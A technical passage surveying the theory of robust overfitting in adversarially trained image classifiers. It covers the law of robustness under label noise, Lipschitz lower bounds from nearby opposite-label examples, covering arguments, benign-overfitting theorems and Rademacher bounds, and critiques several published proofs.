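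The appendix to Liu and colleagues' paper repeats the proof of the law of robustness with γ in place of τ, and a few steps need repair. One step must show that the label noise zᵢ nearly cancels out over the training set. This step needs the absolute value of the average of zᵢ, as in Bubeck and Sellke's original proof. The appendix instead uses the average of |zᵢ|, which does not shrink as n grows and stays at 0.36 with 10% flipped labels.

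A more interesting error is in the step from one function to the whole class. That step uses a grid of models, which must be allowed a slightly higher loss, so the appendix raises C by γ/2 and assumes that γ falls by exactly half. But h depends on C and may drop when C rises, so γ may fall by more than half. Subtracting h² first and then using the grid only for the clean loss, where h no longer appears, fixes this.

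The models in the grid should also have Lipschitz constants of at most L, which changes a constant inside the logarithm. Finally, the proof treats γ as a fixed number, but γ is random because h depends on the training sample. One can fix a value in advance and state the theorem for samples in which γ is at least that value. The result keeps its form with these repairs.

### Easy and hard examples together

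Theorem 7 covers training data from a single distribution with a single noise level, but real training sets mix clear images with ambiguous ones. Liu and colleagues stated the theorem in a 2021 preprint, and the journal version adds Corollary 8 for such mixtures. The corollary divides the data into components, each with its own variance σᵢ², number of examples nᵢ and adversarial training loss Cᵢ. Each component yields a value γᵢ and, if γᵢ is not negative, a lower bound on L. All these bounds apply to the same network, so L must be at least the largest of them.

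Suppose there are two components of equal size, with h = 0. The easy one has σ² = 0.05, which corresponds to flipping about 1.3% of labels, and the hard one has σ² = 0.5, which corresponds to flipping about 15%.

| | Easy component | Hard component |
|---|---|---|
| Label variance σ² | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Loss early in training | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| γ early in training | 0.01 | −0.4 (no bound) |
| Loss late in training | 0.01 | 0.05 |
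| γ late in training | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Early in training, only the easy component gives a bound, and it is tiny. Late in training, the hard component's bound is about 11 times the easy component's, ignoring logarithms. The overall bound has grown about 45-fold, almost entirely because the network has now fitted the hard examples. Since each bound scales with γᵢ√nᵢ, the hard component would give the larger bound late in training even if it had less than 1% as many examples as the easy one.

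Splitting the data also strengthens the result. Early in training, the pooled data have an average loss of 0.47, above their average variance of 0.275, so they give no bound. Late in training, the pooled γ is 0.245, and the pooled bound is about a quarter lower than the bound from the hard component alone, even after allowing for twice as many examples. Splitting does slightly lower the confidence, since with K components all K bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − Kδ, not the 1 − δ stated in the corollary.

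The corollary concerns the label variance σ², while the experiments of Liu and colleagues sort examples by their average training loss. They connect the two by noting that σ² is the expected test error of a well-trained model, so components with a large σ² have a high loss. But a high loss does not imply a large σ², since an unusual photograph of a truck may have a high loss even though nobody would dispute its label.

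Mislabelled examples show the problem most clearly. If a fraction q of the labels in a group are flips of an otherwise clear label, the group's variance is 4q(1 − q), which peaks at 1 when half the labels are flipped and returns to zero when all of them are. A group with only wrong labels would therefore count as noiseless, because within the group the image determines the label. Selecting examples by their loss also selects them partly by their labels, so the selected examples are no longer independent draws from one component. The corollary is consistent with the idea that hard examples drive robust overfitting, but it doesn't directly apply to a set of the 10,000 hardest images.

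### The effect of the budget

Liu and colleagues claim that the lower bound increases with ε for fixed C and σ², and they repeated the claim in their ICML 2025 presentation. In the theorem, ε affects the bound only through h, and the definitions allow h to vary very little.

The clean loss cannot be negative, so the derivation above implies that h² ≤ C, and hence that γ ≤ σ² for any budget. The original law gives the same σ² for a network that fits its clean training labels perfectly without any adversarial training, so no budget can raise the bound of Theorem 7 above the original law's bound for such a network.

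The limit on the outputs tightens this further. An interval of half-width h around f(x) fits between −1 and 1 only if f(x) is at least h away from both ends. The clean error is then at least h, and the attacker adds at least another h. The perturbed error is at least 2h on every example, so C ≥ 4h², and

σ² − C ≤ γ ≤ σ² − ¾C.

With σ² = 0.36 and C = 0.10, γ lies between 0.26 and 0.285, so the budget can raise the bound by at most about 10%, apart from a slight effect through the logarithm. The budget's possible contribution vanishes as C approaches zero, which is when robust overfitting is worst.

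In practice even this small contribution is probably absent, because h is a minimum over every model in the class with loss at most C. If one of these models fits the perturbed training set perfectly, its output is constant within ε of each training input, so every hᵢ is zero for that model. The minimum includes this model at every value of C, so h(C, ε) = 0 and ε drops out of the theorem. More generally, if C* is the lowest adversarial training loss that any model in the class can reach, then h² is at most C*/4. Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that modern networks have enough capacity to fit the training data perfectly even under attack, which would make h zero.

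Even without a perfect fit, the minimum is zero if any qualifying model outputs exactly 1 at a single training image, because the attacker cannot raise that output any further.

A class that cannot fit the data can have a positive h. An example is the class of functions f(x) = θx on [−1, 1], with θ between 0.5 and 1, trained on the inputs 0.5 and −0.5 with labels +1 and −1. A perturbation of size ε moves the output by θε in either direction, so h is at least 0.5ε and grows with the budget. But none of these functions has a squared error below 0.25, even on clean inputs.

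Liu and colleagues argue that for deep networks h increases with ε "almost surely", because attacks usually end at the edge of the allowed region. This shows that a larger budget usually lets the attacker move the output further in the harmful direction. But h measures the smallest two-sided movement over all examples and all qualifying models, and we can't infer anything about that from where attacks usually end.

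Comparing budgets at a fixed C also doesn't reflect what happens in practice. A larger budget makes the perturbed training set harder to fit, so C is usually higher after the same number of epochs. With h = 0, the higher C lowers γ, and Theorem 7 gives a weaker bound for the larger budget. Wei and colleagues nevertheless found more severe robust overfitting at larger budgets, as did Liu and colleagues, so Theorem 7 can't explain this trend.

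### Opposite labels close together

A direct argument does make the required slope depend on ε. Suppose two training inputs lie at distance r and carry the labels +1 and −1, and the model outputs the correct label everywhere within ε of each. The nearest points of the two regions are only r − 2ε apart, and the output has to change by 2 between them. Therefore

L ≥ 2 / (r − 2ε).

This bound holds in any norm, provided L, r and ε all use the same one. It does not assume label noise or isoperimetry, and it does not depend on the number of parameters. If the model's output is only within e of each label throughout the two regions, the 2 in the numerator becomes 2 − 2e. When r is smaller than 2ε, the regions overlap and no function can fit both labels.

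How much this matters depends on how close the classes are. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) computed the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the nearest training image of another class. The table lists the smallest distance in each of their four datasets and adds the resulting bounds on L, in ℓ∞ units with colour values from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

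| Dataset | Budget ε | Smallest distance r | 2/r (clean fit) | 2/(r − 2ε) (fit within ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 9.4 | 13 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 21 | 63 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 11 | 12 |

Requiring labels to stay constant within the perturbation budget raises the minimum slope by about 40% for CIFAR-10. It triples the minimum slope for SVHN, because the budget takes up two thirds of the distance between the closest pair of differently labeled images. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images: a pair of duplicates with different labels and one very noisy image. With the duplicates included, no continuous function fits every label. Yang and colleagues found a handful of similar cases in Restricted ImageNet.

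These bounds are the best possible for the training set if the model can be any function at all. Yang and colleagues construct a robust classifier for separated classes from the distances to each class. A version of their function for two classes is

f(x) = [ distance to the nearest −1 example − distance to the nearest +1 example ] / (r − 2ε),

with any output beyond ±1 cut back to ±1. Each distance changes by at most the length of the step that x takes, so L is at most 2/(r − 2ε). At any point within ε of a +1 example, the first distance is at least r − ε and the second at most ε, so the output is exactly 1. A Lipschitz constant of 13 is therefore enough to fit the whole perturbed CIFAR-10 training set for any one class against the rest. To store all the training images, however, this function needs about nd numbers, the same count that the law of robustness associates with smooth fitting.

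The theorem of Yang and colleagues and Theorem 7 rest on conflicting assumptions. If different classes are always at least some positive distance apart, each image has only one possible label, so σ² = 0. Then γ is at most −¾C, and Theorem 7 gives no bound. We cannot tell which assumption is right from a sample in which almost no image appears twice. The SVHN duplicates show that σ² is not exactly zero for that dataset, but they are only one pair among more than 73,000 images.

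In this argument, label noise and the budget can reinforce each other. After an image's label is flipped, its nearest neighbours from its original class have the opposite label, and they may be much closer than images of other classes. If a flip created a pair with opposite labels 0.08 apart, the bound at ε = 0.031 would rise from 25 for a clean fit to 111 for a fit within ε. A pair closer than 0.062 would make the fit within ε impossible. Liu and colleagues are therefore plausibly right that noisy labels do more harm at larger budgets, but the reason is the distances between examples, which Theorem 7 leaves out.

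### The size of the bound

Theorem 7 requires a large training set before it gives any bound. At 95% confidence, the expression inside the second logarithm is positive only if

nγ² > 2¹¹ · ln 80 ≈ 8,970.

A network that fits 10% flipped labels perfectly has γ = 0.36. At that value, the theorem requires about 69,000 training examples for 95% confidence. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 examples, the confidence cannot exceed 83%. Reaching 95% with that many examples would require γ above 0.42, which means at least 12% flipped labels and a training loss of almost zero.

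The requirement is much larger for the two-component example. The easy component, with γ = 0.01 early in training, would need about 90 million examples of its own, and the hard component, with γ = 0.45 late in training, would need about 44,000. On a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, the hard component overtakes the easy one almost entirely outside the range in which the corollary holds.

To calculate the bound in a case where it holds, suppose we have 70,000 training images in the CIFAR-10 format, so d = 3,072, and a ResNet-18 with p = 11 million parameters. Let γ = 0.36, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the inputs are scaled so that a typical image lies at distance 1 from the average image, as isoperimetry with c = 1 requires. The only remaining unknown is WJ, the size of the parameter set times the sensitivity of the output to the parameters.

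| Assumption about W and J | log(4WJ/γ) | Lower bound on L |
|---|---|---|
| WJ = 1 | 2.4 | 0.008 |
| WJ = 10¹⁰ | 25 | 0.0025 |
| General estimate for 18 layers | about 420 | 0.0006 |

The last row uses Bubeck and Sellke's estimate that J is at most of order (WQp)^D for a network with D layers. This W limits the size of each weight, and Q is the number of places where the network reuses a weight. Here the weights are at most 1 in size and Q is 1,024, since a convolution on a 32 × 32 image applies each of its weights at every position. The estimate is pessimistic, and for well-behaved networks the true value is probably closer to those in the upper rows.

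On the same scale, a model with outputs of ±1 withstands an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on every image if L is below 8, so the bound is at least a thousand times too small to rule out robustness. Two ordinary training images give a much larger bound. Typical images lie about 1.4 apart on this scale, so L is at least 1.4 if two of them have opposite labels and the network fits both. Even with WJ = 1, the bound reaches 1 only for networks with about 700 parameters or fewer, which could not fit 70,000 noisy labels.

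The gap is wider for the closest CIFAR-10 pair. In ordinary pixel units, the bound of 0.008 becomes about 0.0006, while the two-point argument gives 13. However, the two-point argument assumes that the network fits two particular examples throughout their regions, whereas Theorem 7 assumes only a low average loss.

Even if the factor 1/2⁷ and the logarithm were set to 1, the bound would be only 1.6. Liu and colleagues simplify their formula by assuming that p is much larger than n and d, as it is for modern networks, but the formula becomes less informative as p grows relative to nd. Theorem 7 can show whether the minimum slope rises or falls with σ² and C, but the increase it guarantees during training is too small to explain a rise of several points in robust test error.

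### Cross-entropy training

Like the original law, Theorem 7 also applies to networks trained with cross-entropy, as long as C is their squared error on the worst perturbations. With two classes, the same perturbation is worst for both losses, because both increase as the output moves away from the label. (With PGD, which may miss the worst perturbation, the result is an underestimate of C.)

With ten classes, one can apply the theorem to one class against the rest, but the perturbation that most increases the ten-class cross-entropy may not be the one that most changes the output for that class. The clean training loss avoids this problem because it requires no attack. The extension of the law of robustness by Das and colleagues covers cross-entropy directly, but for clean training examples.

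The choice of loss also affects whether training gets below the noise level. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports an experiment with the cross-entropy loss that replaced a growing share of the labels, from none to all, with uniform noise. The network's Lipschitz constant fell steadily as the noise increased, the opposite of what one might expect from a quick reading of Theorem 7.

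There is no contradiction if the networks did not fit the noise. Under random flips at rate q, the best possible output is 1 − 2q times the output for clean labels, so the ideal function becomes flatter as the noise grows. When every label is random, the best prediction is the same for all inputs, so its slope is zero. More noise requires a steeper function only if training continues until the network fits the individual noisy labels. The bound rises with σ² for a fixed training loss C, but networks trained for the same time on data with different amounts of noise will usually have different losses.

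### From a steep function to robust test error

Liu and colleagues justify treating L as a measure of vulnerability by citing work that uses Lipschitz constants to bound the effect of an attack. A rising lower bound on L shows only that this guarantee gets weaker, and the model may make no more errors than before.

*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives an extreme example. A classifier can separate two training points from different classes with a plane halfway between them. Its output jumps at the plane, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Yet perturbing either training point by less than half the distance between them doesn't change the predicted class.

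The distance-based function for SVHN shows that the Lipschitz constant can rise as training loss falls without any change in robust error. Dividing by r gives a function with L = 21 that exactly fits the labels of the clean inputs but not those of the perturbed inputs. Dividing by r − 2ε fits both exactly, which reduces the adversarial training loss to zero but triples L to 63. The two functions have the same sign at every input, so they have the same decision boundary and the same robust error on any test set.

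Slopes near real images should be more informative than the global constant. To estimate them, Yang and colleagues searched within the budget around each test image for the perturbation with the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged these ratios. Their results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 include networks with and without dropout, which switches off random units during training. Gradient regularisation penalises steep slopes at the training inputs. The last column shows the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data.

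| Training method | Average local slope | Robust test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 426 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 21.3% | 3.9 |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 43.5% | 49.9 |
| Adversarial training with dropout | 31.6 | 43.1% | 44.1 |
| TRADES | 13.1 | 48.6% | 42.7 |
| TRADES with dropout | 8.1 | 52.3% | 26.5 |

As expected, the two methods with the flattest outputs, TRADES with and without dropout, are also the most robust. But gradient regularisation and plain adversarial training have nearly the same local slope, and one has twice the robust accuracy of the other. The slope predicts the robust generalisation gap even less well. Standard training has by far the steepest function but no gap, because it performs equally badly on perturbed training and test images. Adding dropout to adversarial training made the function steeper and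 the gap smaller, whereas on SVHN it reduced both the slope and the gap. These comparisons are all between training methods, so they do not show how slope and robust error change together within one training run.

*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) examines how many pairs of training examples from different classes are incompatible with a given ℓ∞ Lipschitz limit. It finds that limits below roughly 4 can prevent the training error from reaching zero, and concludes that a robust network should change sharply near class boundaries and be smooth elsewhere. The figure of 4 is consistent with the CIFAR-10 distances, since the closest pair requires a slope of 4.7 if the labels are 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1.

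To link the theorem to robust overfitting, one would therefore have to prove that the steep regions lie within ε of typical test images and that the prediction changes there. This difficulty does not arise for linear models, because the slope is the same everywhere and one can compute the robust test error exactly.

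## When fitting noisy or hard data destroys robustness and when it does not

In *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania, Kanade and Torr argued that a model can memorise wrong labels and still have low test error, yet be easy to attack. Benign overfitting means fitting the training data perfectly, noise included, with little harm to test error. They counted the test inputs that lie within ε of a training example whose wrong label the model has memorised, rather than asking where the function is steep.

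### Wrong labels as targets for an attacker

Suppose a training image of a truck is labelled "frog" and the model has memorised it. A new truck image will almost never match that one exactly, so ordinary test accuracy barely falls. But an attacker can turn any truck image within distance ε into the mislabelled one, and the model will classify it as a frog. Where the data are dense, a few wrong labels can make the model vulnerable to attack across a whole region of inputs.

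*A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) restates the original theorem. The theorem assumes that balls of radius ε/2 together hold a share c₁ of the data, and that each ball holds at least a minimum share and contains only one class. With enough training examples, any classifier that fits all the noisy labels then has a robust error of at least c₁. Paleka and Sanyal see no reason to expect such balls in real image data, and their own Theorem 2 does not assume them.

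They assume that each input has one correct class and that each training label is wrong with probability q, independently of everything else. Choose any bounded region A of input space. Let P(A) be the share of the data in it and N the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover it. If

n ≥ ( 8N / (q·P(A)) ) · ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier that fits all n training labels has a robust error of at least P(A)/4, measured against the correct classes. The theorem holds for any norm, any number of parameters and any training method.

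The proof picks the class with the larger share of A, which keeps at least half of P(A). It then drops every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of that class's share. The dropped balls hold at most half of the share in total, so the remaining balls cover at least a quarter of P(A). Each remaining ball has enough probability that, with n as above, they almost certainly all contain a mislabelled training example. Any two points in a ball of radius ε/2 are at most ε apart, so an attacker can move every input of that class in the ball onto the mislabelled example.

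If the data fill k dimensions, the required number of examples N scales as ε^(−k), so doubling the budget ε divides N by roughly 2^k. Adversarial training strengthens the effect. If a model gives the wrong label everywhere within ε of the mislabelled truck, an attacker can move any truck within 2ε into that zone with a perturbation of size at most ε. Theorem 2 therefore holds with 2ε in place of ε for models that fit their perturbed training set.

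With 10% wrong labels and 95% confidence, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are enough only if N is at most 77. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, all such photographs would have to fit into 77 groups of near duplicates, with no colour value differing by more than 8 brightness steps within a group. Even a guarantee of 1% robust error would require four such groups to hold 4% of all images. For MNIST with ε = 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that covering the whole pixel space would take about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples. Counting the balls gives 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is also unattainable.

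This requirement cannot be lowered without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal take inputs spread evenly over a unit sphere in d dimensions and a classifier that returns the memorised label at each training point and the correct class everywhere else. The classifier fits 1.01^d noisy examples, about 2 × 10¹³ for d = 3,072. But for ℓ2 budgets below 1/4, its robust error goes to zero as d grows, because almost no input lies near a training point. The example is artificial in that almost the whole sphere belongs to a single class.

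Real networks lose far more robustness than Theorem 2 requires. In the experiments of Sanyal and co-authors, a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 reached about 80% robust error at ε = 0.001 when 70% of the labels were wrong, and at ε = 0.004 when only 10% were wrong. If covering explained this trade-off, quadrupling ε would have to offset a sevenfold drop in the noise rate. Then 4^k = 7, so the dimension k of the data would be about 1.4, which is implausibly low for photographs.

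Paleka and Sanyal conclude that the way networks fit wrong labels worsens the loss of robustness. In their example, the data lie on a line in a two-dimensional plane. One family of classifiers fits a wrong label by changing its output at that single point. Another can fit it only with a T-shaped region, whose thin stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide bar lies just off the line. A small perturbation off the line can then change the classification of any input beneath the bar. With about 1/q training examples, and so about one wrong label, the T-shaped family already has a robust error bounded away from zero, while the first family can keep it at order ε. It is not known whether neural networks behave like the T-shaped family. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, a number of examples polynomial in the width and in d is enough to guarantee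 harm to robustness.

### Random flips and human mistakes

The theorem assumes that labels are corrupted at random. An attacker who chose which labels to corrupt would do somewhat more damage, but not much more. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random flips at the same rate do at least half as much damage, provided the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor and the budget is twice as large.

Human mistakes are less harmful than random flips, because people tend to mislabel unusual images. Suppose half of the data fall into a few common types and the other half into many rare types. Random flips put some wrong labels on the common types, where each one makes many inputs vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. If the same number of wrong labels fall only on rare types, a model can memorise them all and leave almost no inputs vulnerable. With q = 0.1 and labels of ±1, the label variance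 σ² is 0.36 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. The law of robustness would therefore give similar bounds for the two datasets, even though every model that fits the labels has a substantial robust error on the first and some models have almost none on the second.

Paleka and Sanyal tested this on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that three people had relabelled. The majority label was wrong for about 9% of the images in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. They trained separate ResNet-34 networks to fit all the human labels, all the clean labels, and all the labels after random flips at the same error rates. Under PGD attacks, random flips hurt robustness more than human mistakes did on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on clean labels.

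The images that people mislabelled also had higher memorisation scores, which measure how much the loss on an image rises when it is left out of training. This fits the explanation that these images are unusual. Another possible explanation is that people confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, whereas random flips also mix up dissimilar ones, such as trucks and frogs. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and Paleka and Sanyal report no adversarial training in it. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that results with random flips carry over to the mistakes already present in CIFAR-10.

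### Hard examples in a linear model

For linear classifiers, one can work out the damage exactly. Liu and colleagues study logistic regression under ℓ2 attacks with more dimensions than examples. An input with label y = ±1 is

x = y·a·u + noise,

where u is a fixed direction of length 1, the noise is standard normal in every coordinate, and the separation a measures how far each class mean lies from the origin. The data mix several components with different separations, and components with a small a are hard. Nobody flips labels here, but the classes overlap, so the labels are uncertain all the same. The label variance is about 0.45 for a = 1 and 0.004 for a = 3.

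Their Theorem 1 states that if a linear classifier can fit the perturbed training set, adversarial training by gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction, whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. An ℓ2 attack with budget ε brings every example closer to the boundary by the same distance ε, so the maximum-margin direction does not depend on ε. Adversarial training therefore converges to the same decision boundary as ordinary training. In this model, ε affects robust test error only through the attack on the test data.

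Theorem 2 gives that error. After training on a component with separation a, the robust error on test data with separation b is

P( Z > b·g(a) − ε ),

where Z is a standard normal variable and g(a) is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and u. For a mixture of test components, one averages these errors. Liu and colleagues express g through constants that depend on the noise. When d is much larger than n, it is close to

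g(a) ≈ a / √(a² + d/n).

This is because the learned direction is then roughly the sum of all yᵢxᵢ. The signal parts of these vectors sum to a vector of length na, while the noise parts point in different directions and sum to one of length only about √(nd). Harder training data have less signal and the same noise, so g is smaller and the robust test error is higher.

The formula contradicts Corollary 3's stronger claim that the difference in robust error between training on hard data and training on easy data always grows with ε. For example, suppose n = 1,000, d = 80,000, and the separation is 1 for the hard training data and 3 for the easy training data and nearly all test data. The average test margin b·g(a) is then 0.33 after training on hard data and 0.95 after training on easy data.

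| Budget ε | Robust error, hard training data | Robust error, easy training data | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.9% | 17.0% | 19.9 |
| 0.5 | 56.6% | 32.5% | 24.1 |
| 0.64 | 62% | 38% | 24.4 |
| 1 | 74.8% | 51.8% | 22.9 |
| 2 | 95.2% | 85.2% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 1.7 |

The difference peaks when ε reaches the midpoint between the two average margins (0.64 here), then shrinks because both models fail on almost every input. Most of the difference exists without any attack: it starts at 19.9 points, and increasing ε adds at most 4.5.

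The proof in the paper's Appendix B.3 requires b·g(a) to exceed ε for every test component, and it wrongly infers this from the separability of the training data. The model can separate the training examples by memorising their individual noise, which does not help on test data. In the example, the training data remain separable up to a budget of about 9, but the condition on the test margins fails beyond 0.33. The corollary is correct as long as ε stays below all the average test margins. For larger budgets, the difference may keep growing at first, but it must eventually fall.

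Theorem 2 supports Liu and colleagues' main claim that harder training data lead to worse robust test error. But it compares finished models, so it does not show that the error rises during training.

### Theorems in which overfitting is harmless

Three papers prove the opposite for adversarial training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu) covers linear models. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) covers two-layer networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) covers a simplified transformer, an architecture that splits an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. In the table, ±μ are the class means and ‖μ‖ is the signal strength, which corresponds to a in the previous model. "Order" leaves out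 constants and logarithms.

| | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Linear classifier | Two layers, only the first trained | One attention layer, fixed linear output |
| Inputs | ±μ plus noise, independent across coordinates | The same, with log-concave noise | One signal patch of length ‖μ‖, other patches pure Gaussian noise |
| Wrong labels | Small constant rate, may depend on the input | The same | None |
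| Permitted budget | ℓp, below a constant and below the training margin | ℓ2, up to order ‖μ‖²√(n/d) | ℓ2 per patch, up to order ‖μ‖ |
| Dimension d | At least order n² and n‖μ‖² | At least order n², n²ε² and n‖μ‖² | At least order n² times the attention width |
| Signal | ‖μ‖ above order d^(1/4), at most d^(1/2) | ‖μ‖⁴ above order d (smooth activation) or d/n (ReLU) | n‖μ‖² at least of the order of a noise patch's squared length |
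| Robust test error | Noise rate plus a small term | Noise rate plus a small term | A small term |

When test labels are noisy, no classifier can have an error much below the noise rate, so the first two results are nearly optimal. The small terms shrink exponentially as the signal grows, and they increase with ε.

Chen and colleagues cover attacks in any ℓp norm with finite p. For p above 2, the attacker's advantage grows with dimension, and it approaches ε√d as the norm approaches ℓ∞. The factor √d also converts an ℓ∞ budget to Euclidean length. Wang and colleagues call the linear result questionable because its proof does not show that the trained classifier has a small robust training error. The proof does have this gap, but it is easy to close, at least for ℓ2 attacks. Chen and colleagues assume that ε is below the training margin, and Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues then implies that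 adversarial training eventually fits every perturbed example.

Wang and colleagues prove that the robust training error of their network reaches zero, even on examples with wrong labels. If the attacker's budget is at least ‖μ‖, the attacker can move both class means to the same point, and no classifier has a robust error below 50%. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on 100 synthetic examples with 10% wrong labels, in 500 to 1,500 dimensions and with budgets of 5% to 15% of ‖μ‖. The robust training loss went to zero, while the robust test error settled near 10%. Since n² is 10,000 here, overfitting was harmless even in dimensions well below what the theorem requires.

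The transformer result is about a different kind of noise. Zhang and colleagues have no wrong labels in their data model, so σ² = 0 and their theorem does not cover memorising wrong labels. The network can overfit only by memorising the random patches.

The attack budget ε also changes how the network learns. When ε is below about ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention width, training proceeds much as it does on clean data, and the network learns to attend to the signal patch. At larger budgets, up to order ‖μ‖, the attack prevents this. Attention stays evenly spread, and the network behaves like a linear model, which needs a stronger signal. The paper proves that every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% when the budget is ‖μ‖ or more. A stronger bound holds at a smaller budget. The two possible signal patches are orthogonal and therefore √2·‖μ‖ apart, so an attacker with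 a budget of 0.71‖μ‖ can make them identical, and robust error is then at least 50%.

*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves by direct construction that infinitely many networks can fit the perturbed training set almost perfectly and still have a robust test error of the best possible order. The proof assumes that the classes lie at least 2ε apart in the ℓ∞ norm, that the correct label of every input is clearly more likely than the wrong one, and that ε is small. If the probability of each label varies smoothly enough with the input, about n parameters suffice. Where the law of robustness applies, it requires networks of that size to be steep, so this is another case where steep functions can be robust on test data. The construction does not show that gradient descent would find such a network.

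### Harm without label noise

*Interpolation Can Hurt Robust Generalization Even When There Is No Noise* (Donhauser et al., 2021) makes the point that fitting the training data exactly can reduce robustness even when every label is correct. In linear regression, for example, suppose the labels are exactly θ·x for some unknown θ, there are fewer examples than dimensions, and w is the shortest weight vector that fits every example. An ℓ2 attack of radius ε adds ε‖w‖ to the size of every error. Shrinking w by a small fraction s reduces this addition in proportion to s, but if the inputs have equal variance in all directions, it raises the clean squared error only in proportion to s². Shrinking w slightly therefore makes the model more robust for any positive ε, even though it no longer fits the training data exactly.

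This illustration does not carry over to classification, where rescaling w leaves every prediction unchanged, so overfitting does harm only if it alters the decision boundary. According to Wang and colleagues, Li and Li (2023) proved that this can happen on images made of a signal patch and noise patches, where networks that memorise the noise patches overfit. Li and Li's data resemble those of Zhang and colleagues, whose transformer overfits harmlessly, so the difference must come from the architecture, the signal strength or the budget.

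### Signal strength, budget and noise in one example

The linear model can produce both outcomes. In this example, n = 1,000 and d = 80,000 as before, but the separation of all data is raised to 8 and 10% of the training labels are flipped. The first step of gradient descent from zero weights gives every example the same weight. By the end of training, the classifier has to fit the flipped and correct examples by the same margin, so it gives each flipped example about twice the weight of a correct one. This turns the boundary away from the best direction. The next table shows the share of test inputs that an attacker can push into the wrong class, calculated as if the noise in different examples were exactly orthogonal.

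| Budget ε | 10% flipped, after the first step | 10% flipped, after convergence | No flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.01% | about 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 4% | below 0.1% |
| 3 | 5% | 23% | 1% |
| 4 | 26% | 60% | 9% |

Without an attack, memorising the flipped labels does no noticeable harm. At ε = 4, which is half the separation, the same model shows robust overfitting. Its robust training error falls from about 9% to zero during training, while its robust test error rises from 26% to 60%. Without flipped labels, the boundary hardly moves after the first step, and the robust test error stays at about 9%.

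Flipping labels raises the Lipschitz constant by only 13%. When the final classifier is scaled so that its outputs match the training labels, L is 0.095 with flipped labels and 0.084 without. In this example, label noise does harm mostly by rotating the decision boundary rather than by increasing the slope.

For a weak signal, with n‖μ‖² below d, the average test margin in the linear model is roughly ‖μ‖²√(n/d). Overfitting is harmless when this margin exceeds ε by a few units, since the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Up to constants, the bound of Wang and colleagues for two-layer networks depends on the same difference, ‖μ‖²√(n/d) − ε. In the earlier example from Liu and colleagues, the signal is much weaker and average test margins are below 1, so even a small budget does serious harm. More label noise lowers the margin further, which is why the theorems cover only a small constant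 rate of wrong labels. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens at moderate budgets, where robust overfitting appears in the linear example.

Dimension determines whether the covering argument applies. In the linear example, two inputs typically lie about 400 apart, so an attacker with a budget of 4 cannot reach a memorised example from a test input. Paleka and Sanyal's theorem instead requires training examples so dense that most inputs have a mislabelled neighbour within ε. CIFAR-10 fits neither case. It has far too few images to cover the space of photographs at ε = 8/255, and its dimension d is 3,072, whereas the benign-overfitting theorems would require d to be at least of order n², or 2.5 billion.

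## Upper bounds on the robust generalisation gap

The robust generalisation gap is how much worse a model does on attacked test images than on attacked training images. The laws of robustness imply that a model that fits noisy labels must be steep somewhere, but they do not limit this gap. Learning theory has several ways to bound it from above.

An upper bound that grows during training does not prove that the gap grows, because the gap may stay far below it. A growing gap does not prove robust overfitting either, because the gap also widens when robust training error falls while robust test error stays level. Upper bounds are therefore weak evidence about causes, though they can suggest which quantities to measure.

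### Rademacher complexity

The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions measures how well the class can match coin flips. Give each training example zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) a random sign ξᵢ = ±1, then pick the function g in the class that correlates best with the signs:

R = E[ sup over g of (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ g(zᵢ) ].

For the robust gap, g(z) is the loss on the worst perturbation of x within the budget ε. If this loss lies between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the class satisfies

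robust test loss − robust training loss ≤ 2R + b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For squared error with outputs between −1 and 1, b is 4. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is only 0.02, so whether the bound is useful depends on R. The bound is useless if the class can fit any labels, even under attack. For any choice of signs, the class then contains a model with loss 4 on every example with a plus sign and loss 0 on every example with a minus sign. This makes R equal to 2 and the bound larger than 4, the largest possible loss. A useful bound requires a smaller class, such as models with small weights.

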